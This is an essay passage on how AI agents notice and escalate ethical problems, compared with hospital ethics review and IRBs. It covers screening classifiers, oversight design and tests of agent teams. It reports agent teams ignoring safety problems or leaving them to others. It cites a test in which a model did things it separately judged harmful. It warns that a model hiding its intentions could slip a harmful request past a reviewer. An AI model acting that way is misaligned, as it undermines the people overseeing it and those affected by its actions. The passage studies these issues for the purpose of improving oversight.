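An agent has to notice an ethical problem before it can refer it on its own initiative. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov et al., 2025) compared six language models with non-experts and professional philosophers. The models generally did better than the non-experts on standard moral scenarios, where the important features are easy to see. But when the researchers hid the morally relevant details among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than people. An agent's working files are much more like these cluttered scenarios than the standard ones. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

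DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also gave six models dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, and the models passed between 68% and 100% of them to a human. These rates may not show moral caution, because a choice between killing two pedestrians and three passengers is obviously not an ordinary task. The models also had to predict which choice people would make, and they were often wrong, so they may have passed on the dilemmas because the prediction was hard rather than because lives were at stake.

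In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model had done things during a test that it often judged harmful when researchers asked about them separately. A high score on an ethics quiz is therefore weak evidence that an agent will stop in the middle of a task. A better test would give the agent an ordinary job, such as the sociologist's table, hide a problem in the files, and record whether the agent raises the problem before acting.

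### Who speaks up in a team of agents?

Developers increasingly split work between several agents. This can give each problem more chances of being noticed, but the benefit depends on how carefully each agent looks. In the earlier example, at least one of 11 readers who each had a 40% chance of spotting a problem would almost certainly see it, assuming that each reader looked as carefully as they would alone.

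*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) found that teams of agents acted less safely than single agents on software and consulting tasks. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility: agents in teams checked less and were more likely to ignore problems or leave them to others. Letting them talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work did not reliably help.

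Naming one agent as safety lead did help, and so did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the team. The safety lead resembles the designated nurse in each department of the Japanese hospital who collects cases for the ethics team. When the job belongs to one agent, the others' silence is no longer a reason for it to stay silent. However, a lead with poor judgement could miss the same problems every time, and the others might rely on it too much.

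### Using AI to find cases for ethics reviewers

Researchers have also proposed using AI to improve the older systems. Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) suggested training language models on research-ethics literature and institutions' own records to help IRBs. The models would screen applications before review, check decisions for consistency and offer preliminary analysis, while people would still make the important decisions. The researchers called for pilot studies to test whether this works.

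A model like this could prompt an investigator to explain how a survey will prevent anyone from identifying the nurses on a small ward, before a committee spends time on the project. But a model trained on one board's decisions would probably also learn that board's mistakes, including wrong exemptions like those in the VA audit. A fair test would need independent reviewers and would have to include projects that investigators never submitted.

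An early use of text search in hospitals was to find patients who might have nobody to speak for them. Song and colleagues (2022) searched the notes of critical-care patients at a US academic medical centre for signs that they had no advance directive, could not make their own decisions and had nobody to decide for them. A text search can find these patients without anyone asking for help. But it can find only what someone wrote down, and a note may omit a patient's daughter because nobody asked about family.

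### How AI differs from a hospital or a review board

The most obvious difference between hospital ethics review and AI referral is volume. The median US hospital handles three ethics consultations a year. Anthropic's study of agents sampled 998,481 actions, of which about 0.8% appeared irreversible. A rule requiring human approval for each of those irreversible-looking actions would have produced about 8,000 requests from that sample alone.

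Even a very accurate screener produces mostly false alarms when few actions are dangerous. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and a screener has the 83% sensitivity and 99.6% specificity that Anthropic measured. Out of 10,000 actions, it would catch about eight of the ten dangerous ones and block about 40 harmless ones. Its positive predictive value would therefore be 17%. The much cruder trigger in the invented hospital had the same value, but harmful cases were far more common there.

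Deciding what counts as a case is also harder with AI agents. An ethics consultant sees a patient and an IRB sees a study, but an agent takes many small actions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, including dozens of messages an hour. Having a person approve each one would defeat the purpose of the agent, but some harms emerge only from many messages together. Over a month, for example, the agent could decline nearly every student's request for a meeting without any single refusal looking worth referring.

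Baum and colleagues argue that the person in charge should set the agent's rules, values and escalation conditions in advance, inspect its records afterwards and revise the instructions. Their argument is philosophical, and they don't test whether people would do these things well.

AI developers have a big advantage in record-keeping. Codex keeps transcripts of its sessions by default, including actions nobody reviewed, whereas a hospital would have to reconstruct a missed case from whatever staff happened to write down. But complete logs aren't always usable. Anthropic can't reliably link its business customers' separate requests into whole sessions, and privacy rules prevent its researchers from reading the underlying data themselves. It also can't see whether a customer's staff checked the work later.

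Developers can also replay a case, whereas a hospital can't treat the same patient twice, once with an ethicist and once without. Anthropic gave its classifier the same dangerous commands that the testers had seen, so it could compare the classifier's decisions with theirs. In another evaluation, an outside company commissioned by Anthropic ran each of 72 attacks ten times against each model, which helps show whether a result depends on chance. Researchers could replay the sociologist's task with and without the roster, or with a warning about privacy, to see what makes the agent stop.

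The last difference makes AI systems harder to trust, because an agent often helps decide whether its own conduct gets reviewed, much like an investigator who exempts their own study. A separate reviewer reduces this conflict of interest because it doesn't have to finish the task. But OpenAI's reviewer is itself a Codex agent, and two models with similar training may overlook the same problems. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that their system doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless.
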